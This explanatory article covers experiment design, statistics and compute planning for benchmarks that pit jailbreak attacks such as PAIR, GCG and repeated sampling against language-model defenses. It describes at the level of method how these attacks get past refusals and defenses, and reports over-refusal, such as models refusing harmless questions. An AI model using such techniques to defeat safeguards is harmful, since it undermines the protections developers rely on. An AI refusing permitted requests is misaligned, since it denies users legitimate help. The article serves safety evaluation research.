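# Comparing jailbreak attacks and defenses in a grid: experiment design and the reproducibility of safety benchmarks

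## What a grid of models, attacks and defenses measures

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak attack is a procedure that rewrites a harmful request to try to get an answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. A defense is anything developers add to stop attacks: an input filter, a changed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), an output check or further training. To test these safeguards, researchers run many attacks against many models, with and without defenses, and count the harmful answers. A grid is an experiment that runs every chosen combination of model, attack and defense. A cell is one combination, run over the whole set of test requests. The harness is the software that runs the grid and fixes its prompts, settings and scoring.

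### One request through one cell

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a request for a phishing email among its 100 harmful test requests. In a cell of the grid, the attack first turns that request into a new prompt. If the cell has a defense, an input filter may block the prompt before it reaches the target model (the model under test). Other defenses alter the prompt and pass it on. The target model then generates a response, which depends on the prompt and on settings such as the system prompt, the output length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. An output check may replace the response with a refusal. Finally, the judge, which can be a rule, classifier or language model, labels the response as harmful or not.

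The judge compares the response with the original request, because a rewritten request can lead the model to respond off topic. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into rarely spoken languages. Of the 50 final responses they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal nor harmful help.

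### The attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a cell for which the judge records a success. Take n requests with K responses to each, and let J(i, t) equal 1 if the judge counts response t to request i as harmful and 0 if it does not. A common version counts a request as soon as any one of its responses succeeds:

ASR (any of K) = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

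Other papers average over all the responses:

ASR (average) = (1/nK) · Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t)

Suppose a cell holds 100 requests with 3 responses each, and the judge counts 60 of the 300 responses as harmful. The average ASR is 20%. The any-of-3 ASR could be as low as 20%, if all 60 harmful responses come from the same 20 requests, or as high as 60%, if each comes from a different request. It also rises with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

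*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of responses sampled per request can distort a published comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack, which varies the target's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, an attack that optimizes the prompt. But they used the best of 392 responses per request for their own attack and a single response for GCG, so we can't tell from these figures which attack is stronger. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gives every attack in a family the same maximum number of queries to the target, so an attack with many variants gets fewer repetitions of each. The computation behind each query can still differ between attacks.

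### Sorting attacks by computation and by reuse

The cheapest attack is a fixed template. A person writes a wrapper once, and the harness pastes each request into it.

Repeated sampling also needs almost no preparation, but it requires many responses from the target. The attacker sends the same request repeatedly, with small random changes to the prompt or none, and keeps any response that complies. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, 100 times each in their original wording. A language-model judge recorded a success on half of the requests.

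In a type of attack that needs more compute, a second language model, the attacker model, repeatedly proposes a prompt, receives the target's reply and revises the prompt. For PAIR, a widely used attack of this type, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count up to 60 generations each from the attacker model, the target and the judge for a single request. Without the judge, that is about 60,000 forward passes. A forward pass is one run of text through the network and yields one token, which is a word or part of one.

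Gradient optimization usually takes the most compute and needs access to a model's weights. GCG, the standard example, takes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request at its default settings. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts this at 20 minutes per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-center chip.

These totals combine the compute used to find a prompt with the compute used to sample responses to it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing model robustness, logs the two separately. Repeated sampling uses nearly all of its compute on responses, while GCG uses nearly all of its compute on finding the prompt.

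How often the search has to run is just as important for the design of a grid. A static attack uses prompts that researchers make once and reuse on every target model. A target-specific attack needs new prompts for each target model, and a defense-aware attack needs new prompts for each pair of model and defense. The amount of computation an attack needs does not determine which type it is. GCG is target-specific when researchers run it on the model under test, but it is static when they find prompts on an open model and reuse them on a closed one, which is called a transfer attack. In a test by Chao and colleagues, prompts that GCG found on the open model Vicuna succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna and 4% of requests to GPT-4. The 4% measures how well Vicuna's prompts transfer to GPT-4, and is weak evidence of what a search run directly against GPT-4 would find.

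The same caution applies to defenses, because a low ASR in a defended cell may mean only that nobody adapted the attack to the defense. Chao and colleagues tested defenses with prompts found on the undefended model, and point out that such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and got past them, although most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero.

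### Sorting defenses by where they act

Luo and Han place defenses at six points on the path from training to final answer. Defenses in training change the model. An input guard screens the prompt and blocks it or lets it through, while input modification rewrites the prompt or adds a safety instruction. Defenses at inference act inside the model as it generates the response. Output refinement revises the finished response, and an output guard checks the request and response together and can withhold the response.

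Many papers use a coarser division between model-level defenses, which change the model, and system-level defenses, which add safeguards around it, but they don't all draw the line in the same place. Mazeika and colleagues count system prompts as model-level, whereas Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count defenses that add reminders to the prompt as system-level. The term "system-level defenses" may therefore cover different things in the two papers.

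The position of a defense also affects the computing resources a cell needs. A defense by training produces new weights, so the harness has to load, in effect, another model. SmoothLLM sends randomly altered copies of each prompt to the target. Chao and colleagues tested it with ten copies, so one final response took ten generations.

### A grid of 400 cells

A grid with 8 target models, 10 attacks and 5 defense settings, one of which is "none", has 8 × 10 × 5 = 400 cells. With 100 harmful requests and 3 sampled responses to each, every cell yields 300 responses and the whole grid yields 120,000, each of which needs a verdict.

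The number of attack prompts depends on how far researchers can reuse them. For a single attack at GCG's 20 minutes per prompt, and assuming that all eight models are of the size Mazeika and colleagues timed, the search alone would take:

| Type of attack | Prompts to make | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 100 | 33 hours |
| Target-specific (8 models) | 800 | 267 hours |
| Defense-aware (40 pairs of model and defense) | 4,000 | 1,333 hours |

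The defense-aware version occupies one chip for almost eight weeks before the target produces any responses that count toward the ASR. That helps explain why many grids reuse prompts, but reusing them damages the results most in the defended cells.

### Where the grids came from

Early papers on jailbreaks each chose their own requests, target models and scoring. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. Changing only the number of tokens the target was allowed to generate could change the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching rules common at the time, and that number varied between papers.

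HarmBench, released in February 2024, addressed this with a fixed set of 510 harmful behaviors and a three-step pipeline (make the attack prompts, generate the responses, classify them). It tested 18 attacks on 33 models. JailbreakBench followed the same year with a smaller set of requests, a public archive of attack prompts and responses, and a leaderboard. It standardized how defenses are tested but not how attacks are implemented, since a good attack may have to differ from one defense to the next. The two benchmarks also use different response lengths. HarmBench has the target model generate 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench has it generate 150 by default.

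Both are now mostly of historical interest, though newer work still uses their requests and judges. Shen and colleagues built PandaGuard, in which the attacker, defender, target and judge are interchangeable parts, and used it to test 49 models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that new attacks appear faster than engineers can add them to a benchmark. Its AI agents turn a paper into a runnable attack in 28 minutes on average. Luo and Han test combinations of defenses, which earlier grids mostly left out.

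### Why a grid needs harmless requests

A defense that refuses every message has an ASR of zero. In the 400-cell example, it would score perfectly in all 80 of its cells, but nobody could use the product. A grid therefore has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well as ASR.

*XSTest* (2023) made this a standard test, using safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused many of these questions. For example, one version of Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon. Particular words in the questions apparently triggered the refusals.

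JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and its maintainers flag any model or defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless set, which is a lenient threshold. PAIR had an ASR of 0% against Llama 2 and 69% against Vicuna when neither model had an added defense. Llama 2's result is less impressive given that it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%.

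Testing harmless requests only in plain wording may not show whether a model refuses them under attack. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful and harmless requests by swapping letters for look-alike characters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of each, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with harmful requests alone would put Llama slightly ahead. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. It was 0 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen, although in plain text the gaps were almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.81. The size of the effect depends on the attack as well as the model, since Llama's gap was 0.18 with a second disguise. The evidence comes from four small open models, but it still supports sending harmless requests through the attack.

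In the 400-cell example, 100 harmless requests in plain wording, with 3 responses each, add 12,000 responses (8 models × 5 defense settings × 300). Sending them through all ten attacks adds 120,000 and doubles the grid's total. The plain version is small enough that there is little excuse for leaving it out, yet Beyer and colleagues find that few defense papers fully report the trade-off between safety and usefulness. *AdversariaLLM* criticizes HarmBench for the same omission. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defense tested on 33 models, reports safety and usefulness together because a defense can excel at one by sacrificing the other. Luo and Han go beyond refusals and score the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, which also detects defenses that make answers worse without causing refusals.

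### When two teams get the same result

The usual terms come from *Artifact Review and Badging*, by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). A result is repeatable if researchers can obtain it again from their own computation, reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' code and data, and replicable if an independent group can obtain it with code and data of its own making. ACM swapped the last two terms in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so older papers may use them the other way round. The jailbreak literature also uses the terms loosely. Fang and colleagues describe 30 attacks as "reproduced", although their system rebuilt 8 of them from the text of a paper alone.

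Under ACM's fuller definitions, the second team must match the measurement "with stated precision". If a grid reports an ASR of 20% from 100 requests with no margin of error, that team can't tell how close its own result has to be.

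## What sampling theory says about the size and design of a grid

An ASR of 20% from 100 requests has a margin of error because another 100 requests of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. That margin determines how many requests a grid needs and which differences between cells researchers can believe.

### The margin of error of one cell

The simplest approach treats each request as a coin toss that comes up "success" with probability p. The number of successes among n requests then follows a binomial distribution. A single toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent tosses has a variance n times smaller. The square root of that variance is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the observed ASR and p:

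SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 20 successes in 100 requests, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12% to 28%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Suppose a cell has s successes. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which s or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which s or fewer would. Software computes both from quantiles B of the beta distribution:

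lower = B(0.025; s, n − s + 1), upper = B(0.975; s + 1, n − s)

Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 requests. The standard error is 4.08 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, a range of almost 17 points. Many safety datasets have no more than 150 requests. For 20 successes in 100 requests, the interval runs from 12.7% to 29.2%.

The choice of interval matters most for strong defenses. If an attack fails on all 100 requests, the textbook formula gives an SE of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The Clopper-Pearson interval goes up to 3.6%, so the attack might still work on as many as one request in 28. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 test results with known success rates. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true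 rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well on small samples, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

### Telling two cells apart

Suppose an attack has a true ASR of 50% without a defense and 40% with one. How many requests does a team need to detect the difference? The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. If each cell uses its own requests, the number per cell is:

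n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants come from the bell curve, for a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power. For ASRs of 50% and 40%, n = 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 requests per cell. With only 100 requests per cell, power falls to about 30%, so the team would miss the difference about 70% of the time. For ASRs near 50%, 100 requests per cell give 80% power only if the difference is about 20 points or more. Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 requests per cell.

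Most grids send the same requests to every cell, which helps considerably. McNemar's test makes use of this by ignoring the requests on which both cells agree. It counts the requests that succeed only in the first cell and those that succeed only in the second. If the defense makes no difference, each of these requests is equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin. Here are two possible results for 100 shared requests, both with an ASR of 50% without the defense and 40% with it:

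| Outcome | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in both cells | 38 | 25 |
| Succeeds only without the defense | 12 | 25 |
| Succeeds only with the defense | 2 | 15 |
| Fails in both cells | 48 | 35 |
| p-value, exact McNemar test | 0.013 | 0.15 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the defense had no effect. Case A is convincing evidence of an effect and case B isn't, though both would have the same two ASRs in a table. If 20% of requests change outcome, 15% in one direction and 5% in the other, about 150 shared requests give 80% power, instead of 385 in each cell.

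*PACE* (2026), a study of a defense for AI agents, specifies a paired test, the exact McNemar test, on identical cases with identical sampling settings. *Breaking the Assumptions* treats its prompts as independent and uses an unpaired test, which gives up the advantage of pairing wherever two conditions share prompts. A paired test needs the verdict on every request, so the harness must save each verdict as well as the percentage for each condition.

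The calculations so far assume that requests are independent. But many datasets contain near-duplicates, or the same request in several languages, and these tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group of related questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

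### More requests or more responses

The example grid has three responses to each request. They don't count as 300 independent results, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. Let each request have its own success probability. V_between is the variance of these probabilities across requests, and V_within is the average variance of a single response around its request's probability. With n requests and K responses to each:

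Var(average ASR) = (V_between + V_within/K) / n

Adding requests reduces both parts of the variance, whereas adding responses per request reduces only the second. In Miller's example, the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes V_between 1/12 and V_within 1/6. Going from one response per request to two cuts the variance by a third, going to four cuts it by half, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. With 100 requests and 3 responses to each, a cell has an SE of 3.7 points. A team that wrongly treated the 300 responses as independent would report an SE of 2.9 points.

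For a fixed number of responses, then, it is always more precise to spread them over more requests, provided that new requests cost nothing. In a jailbreak grid each one needs an attack prompt, which can cost far more than a response. Minimizing the variance for a fixed total cost gives:

K = √[(V_within/V_between) × (cost of one attack prompt / cost of one response)]

With a fixed template, producing a prompt takes almost no time, so one response per request is best. For GCG at 20 minutes per prompt, and assuming a response takes 10 seconds, the best number of responses per request (K) in Miller's example is about 15. The benchmark often fixes the number of requests, and then sampling more responses per request is the only way to gain precision.

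Extra responses per request help more when two cells share their requests, because pairing already removes much of the variance between requests. In Miller's example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the requests' success probabilities in the two cells, 100 shared requests and one response to each, the smallest difference a team can detect with 80% power is 18 points. Three responses per request lower it to 12 points, and adding more can't lower it below 8.

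*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of variance for many pairs of language models. In paired comparisons, sampling responses usually contributed more variance than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a difference of 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many answers to between 2 and 4. These figures come from tests of ability, so the gains in a jailbreak grid may differ.

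V_between counts only when the result is meant to apply beyond the requests in the benchmark. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies when one team reproduces another's result. If two teams run the same cell from Miller's example, each with 3 responses to each of the same 100 requests, only V_within contributes to the difference between their ASRs, which should be less than 6.5 points 95% of the time. If each team draws its own 100 requests, V_between contributes too, and the figure is about 10 points. A larger gap suggests that the teams' setups differ.

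Setting the temperature to 0 makes the responses nearly deterministic but doesn't solve the problem. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behavior and can turn variance within requests into variance between them, which repeats can't reduce. Repeats at temperature 0 also capture only small numerical differences between runs. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, has 40 such repeats per condition.

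The variance formula applies to the average ASR. With an any-of-K ASR, extra responses change the quantity itself.

### 800 comparisons

The example grid has 5 defense settings, which form 10 pairs. Comparing every pair for each of the 80 combinations of model and attack takes 800 tests. If no defense had any effect, about 40 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and a paper that reported only those 40 would appear to have found many real differences between defenses.

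The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value then has to be below 0.05/800 = 0.0000625, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole grid under 5%. This stricter threshold reduces power, so telling 50% from 40% with unpaired samples would take about 1,150 requests per cell instead of 385. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/800, the next with 0.05/799 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Other methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. They suit a first search through a large grid, where a few false leads do little harm.

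All of these methods depend on which tests are grouped together. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applies Holm's method to sets of three comparisons, one set per experiment and target model, and acknowledges that this is less strict than correcting for all of the paper's roughly 30 tests. It's better to run fewer tests. For example, comparing each of the four defenses with "none", averaged over the 80 pairs of model and attack, takes four. Researchers should choose these tests before they see the results.

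In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) reject the premise that effects are exactly zero. They worry more about getting the direction or size of an effect wrong, and recommend hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together. For a grid, such a model might build each cell's success rate from separate effects for the target model, the attack, the defense and their combination. It assumes that effects of the same kind come from a common distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data.

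As a result, the model pulls each estimate toward the average of its group, and pulls more uncertain estimates further. Suppose a group of cells averages 30%, and the true rates in it vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A cell with an observed ASR of 50% and an SE of 5 points gets an estimate of 46%. With an SE of 10 points, it gets 40%. This counteracts noise, which usually makes the highest of 80 observed ASRs too high.

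*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such models from the UK AI Security Institute, and says that estimates from a single model need no separate correction for multiple comparisons. In NIST's own test, with 22 language models on three benchmarks, such models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions. One of these, that neighboring cells are similar, is questionable in safety testing. If an attack completely defeats only one defense, that cell differs from its neighbors, and a model fitted to few requests may pull its estimate toward the average, making the defense look safer than it is. Researchers should therefore rerun the worst cells with more requests.

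### Full, fractional and staged grids

An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination, such as an attack that works only against one defense. Researchers can see every interaction among their chosen models, attacks and defense settings by running the full grid, but some combinations may be impossible to run. *SoK* (2025) covers 11 target models, up to 21 attack settings and up to 10 defense settings, but methods that need a model's weights can't run on the six closed models, which leaves 1,662 combinations. An average over all attacks would compare open and closed models on different sets of attacks.

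A full grid also misses combinations of defenses unless each combination counts as a separate setting. Four defenses that can each be on or off make 2⁴ = 16 settings, or 1,280 cells in the example. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) names fractional designs as the natural next step when the number of defenses grows. A standard half fraction runs 8 of the 16 settings, chosen so that each defense is on in half of them. It still gives the average effect of each defense if three-way interactions are negligible. But it confuses each two-way interaction with another, so a benefit from combining defenses A and B looks the same as a benefit from combining C and D. Plackett-Burman designs can screen up to 11 defenses in 12 settings, but interactions between two defenses distort the estimates for individual defenses.

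Staged designs use early results to decide what to run next. Luo and Han, for example, first select attacks on undefended models and then test defenses against only those. This takes far fewer runs, but it misses any attack that does poorly on undefended models and would still beat a defense. The first and last stages should also use different requests, because the attacks that score highest in a small sample do so partly by chance.

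For the example grid, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Cells | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 400 | Combinations of defenses not on the list |
| Fraction with one defense setting per pair of model and attack | 80 | Attacks that beat one particular defense |
| Staged: 10 attacks without defenses, then the best 3 against 4 defenses | 176 | Attacks that are weak without a defense but strong against one |

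Attacks and defenses interact often enough that the 80-cell fraction is a poor choice for final results. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It is also fairly robust to other attacks that aim for the same opening words in the response, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on those words much less. An average over attacks would hide this weakness.

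Researchers can also add samples in stages. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes sampling until each interval reaches a width fixed in advance. With ordinary tests, stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant would be a mistake, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm.

### When two success rates are comparable

A narrow interval does not help if it is around the wrong quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, which researchers should define by stating what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they mean, and what resources and access the attacker has. Two ASRs are comparable if there is conceptual coherence, meaning that comparing the underlying probabilities would answer the question, and measurement validity, meaning that each ASR measures its probability. A medical trial that compared two-year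 survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had.

Attacks with unequal query budgets also can't be compared directly. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Vicuna. The any-of-K ASR was 58% with 5 queries per request, 83% with 15 and 98% with 80. An attack with 80 queries therefore has to be compared with plain requests that also get 80. On GPT-4o, going from 5 to 80 queries raised the ASR only from 7% to 11%, so no single correction applied afterwards would work for both models.

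Chouldechova and colleagues apply this test to an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which gave each attack about 50 tries but each plain request only one. When they sampled 50 responses to each plain request from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, the ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it leaves little evidence that most of the attacks worked better than repeating the plain request.

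Changing the response budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that wraps the request in layers of fiction and one that repeatedly rewrites it. With one response for the fiction attack and up to 25 for rewriting, rewriting led by 64% to 32%. With at most five responses each, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

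*AdversariaLLM* tracks three measures that researchers could hold equal when comparing attacks: queries, time and FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations). The number of queries matters most to an attacker using a paid service that may notice repeated attempts, but it leaves out other computation, such as running an attacker model. Time includes all the computation but depends on the hardware. FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, but they are hard to count for a closed model and don't reflect the risk of detection.

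The toolbox's separate totals for search and sampling matter here because a team can reuse the result of one search in many cells. If a GCG prompt takes 20 minutes to find and a team reuses it in all 40 pairs of model and defense, the search averages 30 seconds per pair. Adding the two totals together would make the same attack appear to need more or less compute depending on the size of the grid. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. A curve of ASR against budget is better still, and would show that GCG can reach substantial ASRs in far fewer steps than its default.

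Tries used to choose settings are part of an attack's budget. An author who tests several templates and publishes the best result has therefore used more tries than the paper reports. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends publishing the ASR of every variant, along with the best and mean ASR and the share of requests that at least one variant breaks.

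Even with equal budgets, the second condition can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from the earlier comparison and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. The judge's mistakes can also differ between target models, and larger samples don't remove that error.

### The dispute over small datasets

Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets, but they also give reasons for using small ones, mainly that they need less computing time. At GCG's 20 minutes per prompt, running a defense-aware attack across the example grid on one chip would take 1,333 hours for 100 requests and about 5,100 hours for 385. Few university groups have that much computing time for one attack out of ten, and small datasets let them test ideas quickly.

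Large effects don't need large samples either. If an attack succeeds on all 50 of 50 requests, the Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower bound of 93%, enough to show that a defense has failed. A well-chosen subset may also be more informative than a random one. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which scores on 100 selected questions closely approximated scores on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000. This may not carry over to jailbreaks, because a subset selected using old attacks may not be representative for a new one.

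One argument against small benchmarks is that the differences papers report can be too small for them to detect. Beyer and colleagues find that key results of a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would be inconclusive on public datasets alone. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and therefore recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. With the correlation Miller assumes, however, the paired variance should be 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the number to about 730. That is still far more than the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

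Small subsets also shift work onto other researchers. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often without explaining the selection. Anyone who wants to compare a new method with these has to rerun the old ones on a common set, so the field may use more computation than it saves.

Beyer and colleagues propose that every new dataset come with a small, fixed development split for quick experiments, as well as the full set for researchers' main claims. They also want the documentation to state which claims each part can support, because reviewers might come to accept results on the split as sufficient. For unpaired cells with ASRs near 50%, a split of 100 requests could support claims about differences of 20 points or more, and a full set of 510 requests, the size of HarmBench, could support claims about differences of 9 points or more.

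## How existing systems divide a grid into jobs and schedule the hardware

A grid with 510 requests takes about five times as much computing as one with 100. Whether a team has the resources to run the larger grid depends partly on how the harness divides the work into jobs, the units that a computer runs in one go.

### Four stages and 7,700 prompts

For each cell, the harness makes the attack prompts, obtains the target model's responses, runs the judge on them and aggregates the verdicts into an ASR, always in that order. HarmBench has a separate script for each of the first three stages, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Another script merges the prompts from parallel jobs.

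Each stage needs to wait only for its own inputs. The prompts for a static attack can be ready before any target model is loaded. A target-specific attack needs the target while it searches for prompts, and a defense-aware attack needs the target with the defense switched on. Once a cell has its prompts, the harness can start generating responses for it, even if searches for other cells will run for days.

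PAIR and similar attacks don't follow this order strictly, because they use the target and a judge during the search. In *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives a verdict after every try, and a PAIR search ends at the first success or after ten tries. If the grid requires three responses per prompt, the harness still has to sample and judge those after the search.

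In the 400-cell example, suppose that 5 of the 10 attacks are static, 4 are target-specific and 1 is defense-aware. With 100 requests, 8 target models and 5 defense settings, the number of prompts to make is:

5 × 100 + 4 × 8 × 100 + 1 × 8 × 5 × 100 = 500 + 3,200 + 4,000 = 7,700

More than half of the prompt-generation tasks belong to the single defense-aware attack. Making new prompts for every cell would take 40,000 tasks, so reusing prompts avoids about 80% of them.

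### Why a few attacks dominate the bill

These 7,700 tasks take very different amounts of time. Pasting a request into a template takes almost none. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that the attack took an average of 34 seconds to find a successful prompt for Vicuna and that the queries cost about three cents. The same paper reports 1.8 hours for GCG on an A100, more than five times the 20 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues report for the same type of chip. Differences in model size and code may explain the gap, but it is a good reason to time a few prompts before reserving a cluster.

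Suppose one of the four target-specific attacks is GCG, at 20 minutes per prompt, and the other three and the defense-aware attack are as fast as PAIR:

| Attacks | Prompts to make | Time per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 static templates | 500 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GCG, target-specific | 800 | 20 minutes | 267 hours |
| 3 others, target-specific | 2,400 | 34 seconds | 23 hours |
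| 1 defense-aware | 4,000 | 34 seconds | 38 hours |

GCG makes a tenth of the prompts but takes more than 80% of the time. At 1.8 hours per prompt, it would take 96% of the time.

The 34-second figure is also too low for a grid with strong defenses. PAIR can stop as soon as it succeeds, but it uses its whole budget when it keeps failing, so its searches take longest in the cells where the defense works. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that GCG is usually run without early stopping, so it takes all its steps whether or not it succeeds.

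Beyer and colleagues count about four times as many forward passes per request for GCG as for PAIR (256,000 against up to 60,000), but GCG's passes are usually much larger. Each one runs a whole candidate prompt, roughly 100 tokens, through the target model, while PAIR's passes mostly add one token to text that the network has already processed. A GCG search therefore processes about 26 million tokens, while PAIR generates at most 60,000, in addition to the prompts that its models read.

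GCG is slow even when drastically shortened. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave it 10 steps with 128 candidates each, which is 1/200 of the default number of forward passes. One run over 200 requests still took 3 to 10 hours on a GPU (the type of chip that runs these models), compared with half an hour to an hour for PAIR or for a set of templates. The compute GCG needs also grows with the size of the target, since every candidate has to pass through it. When Ehghaghi and colleagues replaced a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion, the compute needed to break half of the requests rose by a factor of 20 for GCG and 2.8 for the templates.

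The templates' cost grew so little partly because most of it is for judging. The judge in that study read about 2,000 tokens for each verdict, while a typical response had 180 to 320. By the formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, a judge as large as the target accounts for around 90% of the arithmetic in each step of a template attack. Judging also dominates the cost of repeated sampling in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), where a GPT-4o judge accounted for 95% of the cost when the target was a cheap model such as GPT-4o mini. A shorter judge prompt or a cheaper judge would therefore have saved far more than a cheaper target.

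Shen and colleagues' PandaBench covers 49 models, 19 attacks and 9 defenses. It ran on eight A100s, with paid services for the largest models, and used a reported total of about 3 billion tokens. If every combination ran on all 100 requests, with and without defenses, that is only about 3,200 tokens per request in each cell. A full GCG search for 100 requests would process about 2.6 billion tokens by itself, so the total can't include a separate default search for each target unless it leaves out the candidates that GCG tries. All the attacks that adapt their prompts generated them with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the searches ran once and their results were reused for every target.

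Other teams limited the number of runs by combining attacks and defenses on only one target model, Vicuna 7B. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) ran 13 attacks against 16 defenses with 50 requests. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also tested 14 models, but without defenses. Neither grid can show whether a defense that works on Vicuna also works on another model.

### Loading each model once

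Before a model can respond, the harness has to copy its weights from disk to a GPU. If this takes five minutes, a harness that reloads the weights for each of the 400 cells spends 33 hours on loading. Loading each of the 8 target models once and running all 50 of its cells before moving on reduces this to 40 minutes. A defense that retrains the model adds a second set of weights for each target, which brings the total to 80 minutes. If the harness judges all the responses at the end, it also needs to load the judge only once.

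NVIDIA's *Slurm Deployment via Launcher* gives an example of a grouped job that starts eight copies of Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs and runs four benchmarks on them in turn.

Grouping cells matters most when each one is quick. If a server handles 50 responses at once and each takes 10 seconds, a cell's 300 responses are ready in a minute, so a five-minute load for each cell would take five times as long as generating the responses. A GCG search over 100 requests takes 33 hours on one GPU, so it is better to split the search into several jobs and accept some extra loading. With ten requests per job, loading adds 5 minutes to 200 minutes of searching, and ten GPUs finish in under three and a half hours.

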